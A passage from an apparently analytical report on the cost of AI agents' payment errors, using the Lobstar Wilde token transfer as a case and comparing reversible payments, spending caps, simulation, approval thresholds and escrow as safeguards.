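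He could have sued if the recipient refused to return the money, and his case would have been strong because nobody who asks for $320 has reason to expect $440,320. The recipient's bank would have known who owned the account, whereas on Solana he had only a username and a wallet address.

### The same error as a stock order

An agent cannot give money away through a stock order, because the other side of the trade has to provide something in return. The closest equivalent mistake would be to misread its holding and sell all $440,000 worth of shares when it meant to sell $320 worth.

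On a Sunday, the order would have waited for the market to open, giving Pash hours to cancel it. On a weekday, price bands would have stopped it from selling at a tenth of the usual price. He would probably have received most of the shares' value in cash, though he could not have had the sale cancelled.

A company with a market value as small as LOBSTAR's might not be listed on an exchange. The bands cover only listed shares, so a large order could still have seriously damaged the company's share price.

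To give the shares to treasure David, the agent would have had to ask the broker to move them to another person's account. Brokers usually require signed forms for this and take days to process them, so Pash would have had time to notice.

In most of these cases, a limit or a delay would have stopped the payment before the recipient got the money. Only the ACH reversal could have taken money back without the recipient's agreement.

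### Owockibot

In the same month, Owockibot, another agent with its own wallet, published its private keys. This was arguably a worse mistake than misreading a balance, because it exposed everything in the wallet and any money that arrived later. The loss was a theft that the agent's error made possible.

Owockibot lost only about $2,100, roughly a twentieth of what treasure David made from LOBSTAR, because its wallet held little. If Lobstar Wilde had published its keys instead of sending the wrong amount, it could have lost its SOL as well as its tokens, and the fees that made up for the mistake would have gone into a wallet that a thief could empty.

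People make the same mistake. Francis (2026), in *MIKA Crypto Crashes 99%*, reports that an influencer promoting her own token posted the key to her developer wallet when she meant to post the token's address. The price collapsed within minutes, which also hurt the token's other holders.

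## The expected cost of an error with and without an undo path

Lobstar Wilde's mistake would probably have cost nothing by card, while an instant bank transfer could have lost the whole balance. A firm choosing a payment system for its agent has to consider thousands of payments, most of them correct, so it needs to know the *expected cost* of errors, which is the average loss per payment, including the correct ones.

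### The cost of one action

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a payment wrong, and L the gross loss from an error before any recovery. For shares that the principal can resell, L is only the loss on the resale. On a blockchain the principal cannot count on recovering anything, so the expected cost per payment is

pL

Where an undo path exists, three more quantities matter. Let d be the probability that someone catches the error inside the undo window, r the share of the loss that the principal then recovers, and k the cost of handling the reversal, including staff time and fees. If nobody catches the error in time, the principal loses L. If somebody does, the principal loses (1 − r)L and pays k. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

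p[(1 − d)L + d((1 − r)L + k)] = p[(1 − dr)L + dk]

When there is no undo window, d is zero and the formula shrinks to pL.

Suppose, for illustration, that one payment in a thousand goes wrong (p = 0.001), that each error loses 500 dollars, that the principal catches 80 per cent of errors in time and recovers 90 per cent of the money in those cases, and that each reversal costs 20 dollars to handle. An error then costs (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 500 = 140 dollars in unrecovered money and 0.8 × 20 = 16 dollars in handling, or 156 dollars in all. The expected cost is about 16 cents per payment, compared with 50 cents if the payment is final. Finality makes errors 3.2 times as expensive in this example. The ratio does not depend on the agent's error rate, because p cancels out.

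The value of d depends on the principal's habits as well as the rules. A firm that reviews its agent's payments once a week can catch most mistakes within the five banking days that the ACH network allows for a reversal. If the deadline were 30 minutes, as it is for cancelling a share trade, the same weekly review would catch about 0.3 per cent of errors in time.

Many errors, such as a wrong flight that the airline sold as ordered, also give no ground for a reversal, however soon the principal notices. If half of the errors that the principal catches are of this kind, and the principal doesn't dispute them, d is effectively 0.4. The expected cost rises to about 33 cents, and finality is only 1.5 times as expensive. A principal who disputes such errors does worse than one with no undo path, because r is zero and the 20 dollars are still lost.

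### Error rates that researchers have measured

Of the five inputs, p is the hardest to estimate, because studies of agents usually measure something slightly different.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 language models on 80 payment tasks each. The agents bought data from simulated sellers and paid in real USDC through x402. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 (12.4 per cent of all runs) included a payment or budget error. The most common failures were paying twice for the same data and paying more than the listed price. At that rate, errors on 500-dollar payments would cost an average of about 62 dollars per payment if the payments were final and 19 dollars if they were reversible.

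Ordinary payments should go wrong less often than those in the simulation, where a single task could involve a dozen purchases and sellers set traps. When a seller asked for a second payment for data that an agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases, but an honest seller would rarely make that request.

Three of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, made no payment or budget errors in their 80 tasks. That is too few tasks to show an error rate as low as one in a thousand. A model that made such errors in 3.7 per cent of tasks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 80 without any. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 tasks without an error.

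The benchmark also provides little evidence about L, because the sums were so small. In one task, a seller asked two agents to pay again for a company filing. The agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra tenth of a cent and failed the task. The one running Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for one cent, and passed, so the correct decision cost more than the mistake.

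Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe a 21-day competition in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ether. In a separate test by the system's developers, a Claude model from May 2025 constructed 87 per cent of token swaps correctly, and one from March 2026 constructed 96 per cent. Adding software that validated the model's output raised the figure to 99.9 per cent, or about one error in a thousand swaps. The models' error rates without this software were 40 to 130 times as high.

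Many of these failures would not have lost money. *FIDES-Live* (2026), a study of trading agents, found that 192 of 7,244 cryptocurrency decisions were invalid, but 179 of those were replies in a broken format, which trading software normally cannot execute. Wang and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of x402 transactions on Base reverted in late 2025, so the network cancelled their effects and no payment took place.

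Only well-formed errors, such as Lobstar Wilde's transfer, count towards p. *Intent2Tx* (2026), a test of how well models turn plain requests into Ethereum transactions, gives examples of both malformed and well-formed errors. One small model put a decimal number in a field that accepts only whole numbers, so no wallet could have sent the transaction. Another failed to find the contract address it needed and used an address made entirely of zeros. Ethereum will accept a payment of ether to that address, but nobody can ever spend it.

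### When the undo path is worthless

Rearranging the formula shows what an undo path saves per payment:

pd(rL − k)

The saving is positive only if L is greater than k/r, which is about 22 dollars in the example. Below that, a dispute costs more than it recovers, so a sensible principal does not file one, and the expected cost is pL in either system.

Most x402 payments are far below this threshold. The settlements that Ling and colleagues traced on Base averaged about 32 cents, so a dispute over one would have to cost less than 29 cents to be worthwhile. Even if agents got 12.4 per cent of such payments wrong, the errors would cost an average of about 4 cents per payment, much less than the fixed part of a typical card fee. Allen and colleagues similarly suggest a limit for prediction markets, where people bet on events and a language model may decide who won. The model would settle only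 markets whose total payout is below that limit, so that a mistake stays small.

If software handled disputes for one dollar each, the threshold would fall to 1.11 dollars, which is still several times the average x402 payment.

All of this assumes that the agent's mistakes are about as large as its purchases, which a units error may not be.

### Rare errors that empty the wallet

Suppose that 99 errors in 100 lose 500 dollars, as before, but the hundredth empties a wallet holding 50,000 dollars. The mean loss per error is

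0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 995 dollars

One rare kind of error has almost doubled L. A firm that estimated L from experience could easily miss this. After 50 errors, it would have a 60 per cent chance of not having seen a large one, in which case it would put L at 500 dollars. With L at 995 dollars, the undo path saves 70 cents per payment, twice as much as before.

The other inputs may change with the size of the error. The principal is more likely to notice an empty wallet than a wrong 500-dollar payment, which raises d. But someone who receives 50,000 dollars by accident has more reason to move it quickly, which lowers r.

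Averages also understate the harm to a firm that cannot carry on after losing everything in the wallet. If each payment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of emptying it, the chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 payments is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

An agent that makes 30 payments a day would reach 10,000 payments in under a year. If the principal recovers the full amount after 72 per cent of such errors (the example's 0.8 × 0.9, treated here as the chance of full recovery), the probability of ruin falls to 24 per cent. In the earlier example, where only one payment in 100,000 empties the wallet, the probability is about 10 per cent without recovery and 3 per cent with it.

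Even without an undo path, the principal can reduce this risk by keeping less money in the wallet. Lowering the balance from 50,000 to 5,000 dollars cuts the mean loss per error from 995 to 545 dollars.

### Errors that repeat

The calculations so far treat errors as independent, but software often repeats the same mistake. If a bug sends 100 unwanted $20 payments every hour and nobody notices for six hours, the loss is $12,000.

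Such runs can have the same average cost as scattered errors and still be much harder to bear. Suppose a firm's agent makes 10,000 payments of 20 dollars a month and gets one in a thousand wrong. If the errors are independent, the firm loses about 200 dollars in an ordinary month and can treat this as a running cost. If all the errors come in runs of 600, the firm loses 12,000 dollars in an afternoon once every five years on average, and the agent's record looks perfect between runs.

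An undo path helps with such a run only if the principal can reverse many payments together. Each payment here is below the 22-dollar threshold, so disputing them one at a time would cost 12,000 dollars to recover at most 10,800. If one claim covering the whole run cost 500 dollars to prepare, the principal would keep about 10,300.

When payments are final, detecting the bug only prevents further losses, so an alarm after one hour saves 10,000 dollars and an alarm after six hours saves nothing. When payments are reversible, the principal can still recover most of the money the next morning.

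Errors can also affect many principals at once when their agents use the same model and read the same information. All the agents in Barton and colleagues' competition ran on one model. The competition's rules periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders from a reserve. In tests before the launch, agents saw the price of one such token crash and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, not understanding that holding it could pay better than selling. During the live event, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour without communicating. Barton and colleagues could not isolate the cause of that rush, which may have been ordinary speculation. They think the shared model and instructions probably made it stronger.

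Small changes to the instructions had similarly broad effects. When the developers moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent. A change like that can shift p for every agent on the same day. If many principals then tried to reverse payments at once, banks would have more claims to handle, and stock exchanges would cancel a smaller share of the trades. An insurer covering a thousand firms that used the same agent would also be less diversified than if the firms used different agents.

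### What reversal costs

Payment systems charge for the ability to reverse payments, and the fee applies to every payment, including the correct ones. Assume that a card payment costs 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. On 500 dollars that is 14.80 dollars. An undo path saves 0.72 × 500 − 16 = 344 dollars per error, so it covers the fee only if the agent gets more than 14.80/344, or about 4.3 per cent, of its payments wrong. Below that rate, the final system is cheaper on average. Using the same illustrative values of d, r and k, the break-even error rate varies with the size of the payment:

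| Payment, all lost in an error | Assumed card fee | Saved per error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $1.03 | $2 | 51% |
| $50 | $1.75 | $20 | 8.8% |
| $100 | $3.20 | $56 | 5.7% |
| $500 | $14.80 | $344 | 4.3% |
| $5,000 | $145.30 | $3,584 | 4.1% |

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the firm would pay 14.80 dollars for protection worth 34 cents. This is the best argument for final payments, and it is strong for a reliable agent that makes payments of a few hundred dollars.

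The comparison is a little unfair to cards, because the fee also pays for credit and fraud protection. Bank transfers offer some reversal rights for much less. If a transfer with the same d, r and k cost 50 cents, the undo path would pay for itself at an error rate of only 0.15 per cent.

The comparison also assumes that the agent can lose no more than it meant to pay. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments of 5 dollars from a wallet of 50,000 dollars, and each payment carries the 1-in-10,000 chance of emptying the wallet. Card fees would come to 4,450 dollars, while cutting the chance of losing the whole balance from 63 to 24 per cent would be worth over 19,000 dollars on average. Because the fee depends on what the agent spends and the worst loss depends on the wallet's balance, an undo path is most valuable to an agent that makes small purchases from a large wallet. Keeping less money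 in the wallet would usually help such an agent even more.

The merchant usually pays the card fee and recovers it through prices that all customers pay. An agent's principal therefore sees the card's protection as free and has no reason to give it up unless the merchant charges less for a stablecoin payment. In the 500-dollar example, the merchant saves 14.80 dollars and the principal needs a discount of only 34 cents to compensate for the extra risk, so any discount between those amounts benefits both. Without a discount, the merchant keeps the whole saving and the principal bears the rare large loss without compensation.

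Reversal also encourages false disputes, in which a customer who got what they ordered claims otherwise. If one in a thousand 500-dollar payments led to a successful false dispute, the merchant would lose an average of 50 cents per payment, more than the 34 cents the undo path saves an honest principal.

### When a check pays for itself

A principal who cannot reverse errors can still pay to prevent them, for instance by having a person or a program check each payment before the agent signs it. Suppose a check costs 50 cents and catches 80 per cent of errors. With final payments, it prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.001 × L per payment, so it saves more than it costs when L is above 625 dollars.

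With reversible payments, each error costs less to begin with, and the check has to satisfy

0.8 × 0.001 × (0.28L + 16) > 0.50

which requires L to be above about 2,175 dollars. For losses between the two figures, the principal should check payments made on a blockchain but need not check the same payments made by bank transfer.

False alarms raise these thresholds. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested software that pauses an agent when it lacks information or permission for its next step. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, the software blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, but only 75 to 92 per cent of the authorised scenarios remained usable. If a check wrongly stopped 8 per cent of good payments and releasing each one took 5 dollars' worth of a person's time, the check's real cost would be 90 cents, and the threshold for final payments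 would rise from 625 to 1,125 dollars.

Checking small purchases with a second language model may also be expensive. On the benchmark's research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of $2.20 of computing per question to analyse data that had cost less than one cent.

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent gives less protection than its catch rate suggests. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, studies this problem in software security, where one AI model writes code and a similar one inspects it. Let b be the chance that the agent gets a particular payment wrong and t the chance that the checker then misses the error. The rate at which errors escape both is

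E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all payments and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the payments that confuse the agent also tend to confuse the checker. Multiplying the two average rates, as people usually do, leaves the second term out.

Suppose that 1 per cent of payments involve an unfamiliar token, and that the agent gets a tenth of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is one in a thousand. The checker misses 20 per cent of errors planted at random, but 60 per cent of errors involving unfamiliar tokens. Multiplying the overall error rate by the 20 per cent miss rate predicts 2 undetected errors per 10,000 payments, but the true figure is 6. Because the checker catches only 40 per cent of the agent's errors, a 50-cent check breaks even when the average error loses 1,250 dollars, rather than 625.

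### The irreversibility effect

An irreversible act calls for more caution than its average outcome suggests. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development is permanent. An owner who expects to learn more about the benefits of each choice therefore has a reason to wait that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

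Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. An owner who waits can choose in the second period, after learning the facts. An owner who decides now has to choose on averages. If A is the uncertain benefit of developing the land and B the uncertain benefit of preserving it, the gain from choosing later is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

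This is the *option value* of waiting. It can't be negative, because someone who picks the better choice after seeing the facts does at least as well on average as someone who picks before. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a firm that cares only about average profit should take it into account.

Suppose an agent is about to pay 500 dollars for a file worth 520 dollars to its principal, with a 3 per cent chance that the file is the wrong one and worth nothing. Paying now gains 20 dollars in 97 per cent of cases and loses 500 dollars in the other 3 per cent, for an average gain of 4.40 dollars. A principal that looks only at the average would pay. If the principal could first find out whether the file is the right one, it would gain 20 dollars in 97 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 19.40 dollars. Waiting is therefore worth 15 dollars. If the payment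 is reversible on the terms in the earlier example, a wrong purchase costs 156 dollars instead of 500, and the value of waiting falls to 4.68 dollars.

Whether or not a payment can be reversed, the option value is the chance of an error times the cost of one. This is also the most that a principal should pay for a perfect check. A delay that costs the firm 10 dollars is worth accepting before an irreversible payment but not before a reversible one.

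Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investments such as building a factory. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) notes that firms usually cannot get such money back but can often delay spending it, which makes irreversible investment especially sensitive to risk. Fisher shows that the two theories produce the same formula.

The effect depends on learning something while waiting. The OECD lists the chance to gather more information as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Holding every agent payment overnight would not have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens if nobody had looked at the transfer before morning. UMA's Optimistic Oracle, which reports the outcomes of events to smart contracts, has a delay that allows time for new information. After someone proposes an answer, anyone has 48 hours to challenge it. Allen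 and colleagues point out that relying on people in this way slows decisions.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not the owner develops the land. But a payer can sometimes learn by acting. For example, an agent can send one dollar and ask the recipient to confirm receipt before it sends the rest. This catches a mistyped address, but it would miss a wrong amount in the second payment.

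Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest for a choice between acting and not acting. It is less certain for a choice of how much to commit, such as how many dollars to put in an agent's wallet. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another. Waiting can also be irreversible, since an agent that delays paying for a cheap flight may find the seats gone.

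### Private losses and social losses

If an agent sends 500 dollars to a stranger by mistake, its principal loses 500 dollars and the stranger gains 500. The principal's loss is a *private loss*. The *social loss*, the loss to everyone taken together, is close to zero. Reversing the payment returns the money but uses 20 dollars' worth of people's time, so the reversal is a waste if judged only by total wealth.

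The social loss is larger when the error wastes real resources. If an agent orders 100 mugs instead of one, somebody has to make, ship and perhaps return 99 mugs that nobody wants. The social loss can also exceed the private loss. When an agent or its recipient sells so many tokens that the price collapses, other holders lose money that does not appear in the principal's accounts.

Private incentives can therefore lead principals to spend too much on preventing errors that only move money around. Suppose a principal makes 10,000 irreversible payments, and each error loses 700 dollars to a stranger. A 50-cent check on each payment costs 5,000 dollars in total and prevents about eight errors, which saves the principal 5,600 dollars. The principal comes out 600 dollars ahead by buying the checks, but society spends 5,000 dollars only to prevent a transfer. With the undo path in the example,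 the principal would skip the checks and reverse the errors it caught, for about 160 dollars in handling. Cheap reversal benefits society partly by making such precautions unnecessary and partly by sparing one firm a loss it might not survive.

Finality has social benefits, which Kahn and Roberds (2002) analyse. Finality rules determine when transferring one claim, such as a bank deposit, cancels another, such as a debt. Without them, one person's default can spread along a chain of debts. For example, a data seller who receives 500 dollars from an agent may use it the same day to pay a supplier. If the agent's principal can take the money back three months later, the seller has to keep a reserve or risk being unable to pay. Kahn and Roberds conclude that deciding how final payments should be requires weighing these benefits against the cost of mistaken and fraudulent transfers, so no single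 degree of finality suits every payment.

Finality matters most when the parties don't know each other. Quinn and Roberds observe in *Are On-Line Currencies Virtual Banknotes?* that a merchant can accept a card from an unfamiliar customer because the payment is usually, if not completely, final, whereas a cheque is less certain. A seller of 25-cent files to anonymous agents needs finality even more, since investigating even one buyer would cost more than the sale. x402 meets this need by leaving buyers with the whole cost of mistaken payments.

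People may not choose the payment system that is best for everyone. *Settlement finality as a public good in large-value payment systems* gives an example from European banking. Target, which the central banks run, settles each payment individually and removes the risk that one bank's failure will spread through the system. Euro1, a private network, offsets payments against each other and settles the difference later, which reduces that risk without eliminating it. Target costs its users more, so they have an incentive to use Euro1 in normal times and move to Target in a crisis. Making Euro1 equally safe would cost an estimated 15 to 42 cents per transaction. In this case, private choices produce too little finality. With agents, they may produce too much if sellers insist on final payment because buyers' mistakes cost them nothing.

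The rules on card payments also do not necessarily put losses where they would do the most to prevent errors. *An examination of the fraud liability shift*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, finds that the laws and network rules that divide the losses often do not have reducing fraud across the whole system as their main purpose.

The same question of who can prevent a loss most cheaply has a mixed answer for agents' errors. The principal chooses the agent and its spending limits, and finality gives the principal a strong reason to choose carefully. A seller who receives 25 dollars for a 25-cent file can easily spot the mistake, but has no reason to look for it if the payment is final. The company that built the agent can lower p for all its customers at once, but under most providers' terms it loses nothing from an error, whether or not the payment is reversible.

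## Safeguards that act before settlement

A principal who cannot reverse a payment can still stop it before it settles, hold the money in transit, or arrange for someone else to cover the loss. Firms can already buy or build several of these safeguards, but others exist only as papers, drafts or code on test networks.

### Limits that the wallet enforces

A *loss cap* is a limit, enforced outside the agent, on how much money the agent can lose in one payment or one period. An instruction to the model is not a loss cap. For example, Pash told Lobstar Wilde to make no mistakes, but nothing in its wallet enforced that instruction.

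Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to limit an agent on a blockchain. The principal can put the money in a smart contract and let the agent call only certain functions. The principal can also give the agent's address an *allowance*, a cap enforced by the token's contract on how much that address may spend from the principal's balance. The most flexible option is a smart-contract wallet, an account whose code determines which transactions are valid. Before it pays, the wallet can check the amount, the recipient and the total the agent has spent that day. It can also accept a *session key*, a second private key that works only for stated purposes and expires at a stated time, so the agent never needs the main key.

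Suppose a wallet lets an agent spend up to 5 USDC per payment and 50 USDC per day. If the agent tries to pay 250,000 USDC for a 25-cent file, the wallet rejects the transaction. It also rejects a payment of 25 USDC, but it allows one of 2.50 USDC, which is still ten times the price.

The daily limit matters most when errors repeat. The bug in the last section sent 100 unwanted 20-dollar payments an hour, and a per-payment cap above 20 dollars would not stop any of them. A daily limit of 500 dollars would stop the bug's payments after the first 25, so the firm would lose 500 dollars instead of 12,000.

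A list of approved recipients stops payments to mistyped addresses and strangers. It suits a firm that buys from the same ten suppliers much better than an agent that looks for new sellers through x402. Neither a list nor a spending cap stops an agent from buying last year's file from an approved seller at the correct price.

Principals can also set limits incorrectly. USDC has six decimals, so a cap of 500,000,000 units allows 500 USDC, but the same cap allows only half a billionth of a token with eighteen decimals. Setting a USDC cap as if USDC had eighteen decimals amounts to setting no cap. A dollar limit on tokens without a steady price needs a price feed, which may lag or be wrong. The safest default is to block every token the principal has not listed.

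Checking a rule on the ledger adds to the network fee, usually by a small amount on a cheap network such as Base. The larger drawback is that a tight limit also blocks legitimate payments until someone raises it. Safe, a smart-contract wallet that many firms use, already offers spending limits, and Coinbase offers permissions that cap the amount spent per period and have an end date.

Prepayment also caps losses. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026), a draft from the blockchain company XDC AI, describes x402's batch-settlement scheme, in which a buyer deposits funds in a contract once and signs a voucher for each request. The seller redeems many vouchers in one transaction. A misbehaving agent can lose no more than the deposit through those vouchers.

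### Simulating a payment first

Before sending a transaction, a wallet can have one of the network's computers run it against a current copy of the ledger without recording the result. This simulation shows which balances would change and by how much, and software can compare those changes with what the agent was supposed to do. For the 25-cent file, the rule might be that the wallet's USDC falls by no more than 0.25 and that no other token leaves.

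Simulation takes few resources, and many wallet apps already show users a simulated preview of a transaction. It catches unit errors, and it would have shown that the 50-million-dollar swap on Aave was about to return 324 tokens. It cannot catch errors that don't show up in the balances, such as buying last year's file instead of this year's at the same price. Prices can also move between the simulation and the real transaction.

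Comparing a simulated transfer with the agent's intent may not catch an error, depending on when the software recorded that intent. By the time Lobstar Wilde built its transfer, it had decided to send 52,439,283 tokens. A simulation would have returned that number, which would have matched the agent's latest plan. The check would have caught the error only if the software had recorded the earlier goal, about 4 SOL worth of tokens, before the agent misread its balance.

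Algithami proposes a standard format for such goals, the Transaction Intent Schema, which would let different wallets read the same statement of a transaction's purpose. A companion format, the Policy Decision Record, would log which rules the software applied. Both are research proposals, and neither would help if the agent could rewrite the goal after making the mistake.

### Delays with a right to cancel

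A smart-contract wallet can hold a large transfer for, say, 24 hours before sending it, so that the principal has time to cancel. Early versions of Argent, an Ethereum wallet, delayed transfers above a daily limit to unfamiliar addresses. A similar delay in the DAO's contract made the 2016 rescue possible.

A delay gives the principal an undo window before settlement. Unlike with a bank reversal, the recipient cannot have spent the money, so r from the last section is 1. If the principal still catches 80 per cent of 500-dollar errors and cancelling costs one dollar, an error costs about 101 dollars on average, compared with 156 dollars when a bank can reverse the payment.

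The 80 per cent may be too high, however. People often notice a mistaken payment from its consequences, such as an unexpected parcel or a complaint from the supplier who wasn't paid. None of these occur while the payment is still in a queue, so the principal has to check the queue or receive an alert that is hard to ignore.

Delays also don't suit most x402 purchases, because the signed authorisation can expire within two minutes and a seller of market data won't wait a day for a 25-cent payment. A sensible rule delays only transfers that are large or go to an address the wallet has never paid. Even these delays may cause an agent to lose the seat or price it was trying to secure.

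### Human approval above a threshold

The wallet can instead require a second signature from a person when a payment exceeds a set amount. This stops almost any error that the person would recognise, including some authorised errors, such as buying a ticket to the wrong Paris. The person has to spend time reviewing these payments, and an agent that works at night may have to wait until morning for approval.

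An agent can easily stay under a threshold on single payments unintentionally. If it interprets "get whatever data you need" as permission to buy four thousand 25-cent files, it spends 1,000 dollars without triggering a 100-dollar threshold. The rule also has to count the running total.

People who approve too many requests stop reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*. If an agent makes 30 payments a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, someone who approves every payment will see about one bad payment a month. The same problem occurs in medicine, where a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of computerised drug-safety alerts. A second or third approver may not help much, as three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

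A threshold makes the approver's job more realistic, because errors are common enough among the requests to give the approver a reason to keep reading them. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 1 per cent are legitimately large. It makes ten errors, and half of them inflate the amount enough to cross the threshold. The approver then sees about 105 requests, of which five, or one in 21, are errors.

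The wording of the request also matters. "Send 52,439,283 LOBSTAR?" is easy to approve. It would be much harder to carelessly approve a request stating that the transfer would send the agent's entire holding, with a listed value of about 440,000 dollars, to someone who had asked for 4 SOL. However, the user in the Aave swap ticked the box despite a warning.

### Records signed before payment

Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are published specifications for producing signed evidence of what the user allowed. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Under AP2, a user who is present approves a specific basket, which becomes a *cart mandate*. If the user is absent, the agent works from an *intent mandate*, which states a goal and some bounds. A separate payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved. Verifiable Intent instead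 uses a chain of credentials, and shows the shop only the purchase details and the payment network only the payment details.

These records prevent an error only if software checks the payment against them and rejects a mismatch. An intent mandate with a limit of 200 pounds would then block a purchase at 202. A vague instruction such as "get whatever data you need" produces a vague mandate, and signing it makes it no clearer. Mohammadkhani and colleagues also cite research showing that some AP2 implementations accept a mandate more than once, or in the wrong context, unless the software ties it to a single transaction. This security weakness would also let an agent that loses track of a payment pay twice on one approval.

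Another proposal, Chang's Financial Pre-Attestation, would block any irreversible payment unless the evidence behind the decision is intact, the agent's intent has been isolated from interference, and a human has authorised the payment. Chang, who has patent applications pending on the proposal, claims that this gate would have blocked the Lobstar Wilde transfer. That is very likely true, but only because no human authorised any of the agent's payments, so the gate would also have blocked every correct gift of 300 dollars. The example shows that human approval stops errors, but it is little evidence that the other two conditions do.

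### Escrow for x402 payments

In an *escrow*, a third party or a smart contract holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Shopify, which built an on-chain escrow with Coinbase, describes it as the card industry's two steps, authorise and capture, moved to a blockchain. Both sides know that the money is there and that the seller has not been paid yet.

When an agent orders a 300-dollar translation, it signs an authorisation, and 300 USDC moves into the escrow contract. Once the translator delivers, a company called the *operator* captures the payment, which releases the money to the translator. If the translator withdraws, the operator can void the authorisation and return the money to the buyer. If the operator does neither, the buyer can reclaim the money after a deadline. The operator can also refund a captured payment until a later deadline, using the translator's money or its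 own. The buyer cannot cancel alone before the first deadline, so a principal who notices a mistake within the hour still needs the operator's cooperation.

Coinbase already sells firms a payment service in which an x402 agent can authorise a session that the merchant later captures, voids or refunds. The merchant can set separate deadlines for the three stages. These deadlines block actions but don't move money, so somebody still has to void an authorisation that has lapsed. Agents that sell services through the Agent Commerce Protocol also use escrow. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the buyer's x402 payment goes into one shared contract, which later pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and whoever evaluated the work.

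Escrow is less established within x402 itself. One version of x402's *Payment Schemes* lists three ways to pay, none of them a refundable hold. Another version of x402's documentation adds a fourth, auth-capture, which holds payments in escrow until the seller has served the request. x402r offers a similar extension in which an independent arbiter settles disputes, but the dispute tool it distributes is set up for Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no monetary value.

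#### Deadlines and proof of delivery

An escrow contract has no access to the seller's booking system. If a hotel confirms a room at 5:55 p.m. but the buyer could reclaim the money from 5:50, the hotel may not be paid for the room. Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore propose that the hotel's deadline to confirm should come before the escrow deadline, by a margin that covers the time to send the capture transaction, get it into a block and make it final, plus any difference between the clocks. They have published a specification and a test plan but no measurements.

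Someone also has to decide whether the seller delivered. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a way to do this without a human judge when the purchase is an AI model's output. The seller attaches a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, and the contract releases the money only if the proof is valid. The post reports that, on a test network, producing a proof took 2 to 22 seconds and each request cost about 1.8 cents. The method works for models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters, which rules out the large models that most agents would want to buy answers from.

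Most disputes need human involvement. *ADRP* (2026), a draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would let agents flag a problem, but only their principals could file a claim. Principals would have to accept a pool of arbiters when deploying an agent, and silence during the claim period would count as approval. A filing fee would discourage frivolous claims, but also most claims for only a few dollars. A related draft by Hopley (2026), *Categorical Refund Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, standardises the record of a refund as full, partial or rejected but does not specify how to obtain one. It expires on 1 December 2026.

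#### What escrow cannot catch

Escrow works well when a seller accepts a 25-cent order and sends nothing, because the money never reaches the seller and the buyer gets it back. It can also help if the agent authorises 25 dollars for a 25-cent file, because the operator can capture part of the authorised amount and release the rest.

An escrow contract offers no protection when an agent calls the token's ordinary transfer function and sends 250,000 USDC to a stranger. The money never enters the contract, so the buyer cannot reclaim it after a deadline and no arbiter has power over it. There is also no order to compare the payment with, so the stranger has not failed to deliver anything.

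Escrow also does not protect a principal whose agent orders the wrong thing. The seller delivers what the agent ordered, the operator captures the payment, and any refund depends on the seller's rules. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, those rules set the refundable amount, so the principal gets nothing back for a non-refundable ticket.

A principal can close the first gap by combining safeguards. If the wallet's only approved recipient is the escrow contract, the agent cannot send money directly to anyone else. It might still name the wrong seller or amount, but the escrow contract would hold the money, and someone could still return it.

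### Tokens and contracts with a reversal period

In 2022 the Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed ERC-20R and ERC-721R, reversible versions of Ethereum's two most common token standards. For a short period after a transfer, the sender can ask a group of judges to freeze the disputed tokens. If the judges agree, they hear both sides and then either return the tokens to the sender or release them to the recipient. Otherwise, the transfer becomes final when the period ends.

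Freezing is difficult once the recipient has passed the tokens on. The contract then has to follow them through later transfers and freeze a matching amount in other people's accounts. Some of those people may have paid full price without knowing about the dispute, like the firms in 2010 that had resold shares before exchanges cancelled their purchases. A token that someone might still take back is worth a little less than one whose transfer is final, so two tokens with the same name could trade at different prices. The system also needs a way to pay the judges and rules on who may become one.

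The proposal was mainly about theft, where the evidence is often clear. Judges would find it harder to rule on an agent's honest mistake, a difficulty stock exchanges also face. No widely used token has adopted the design.

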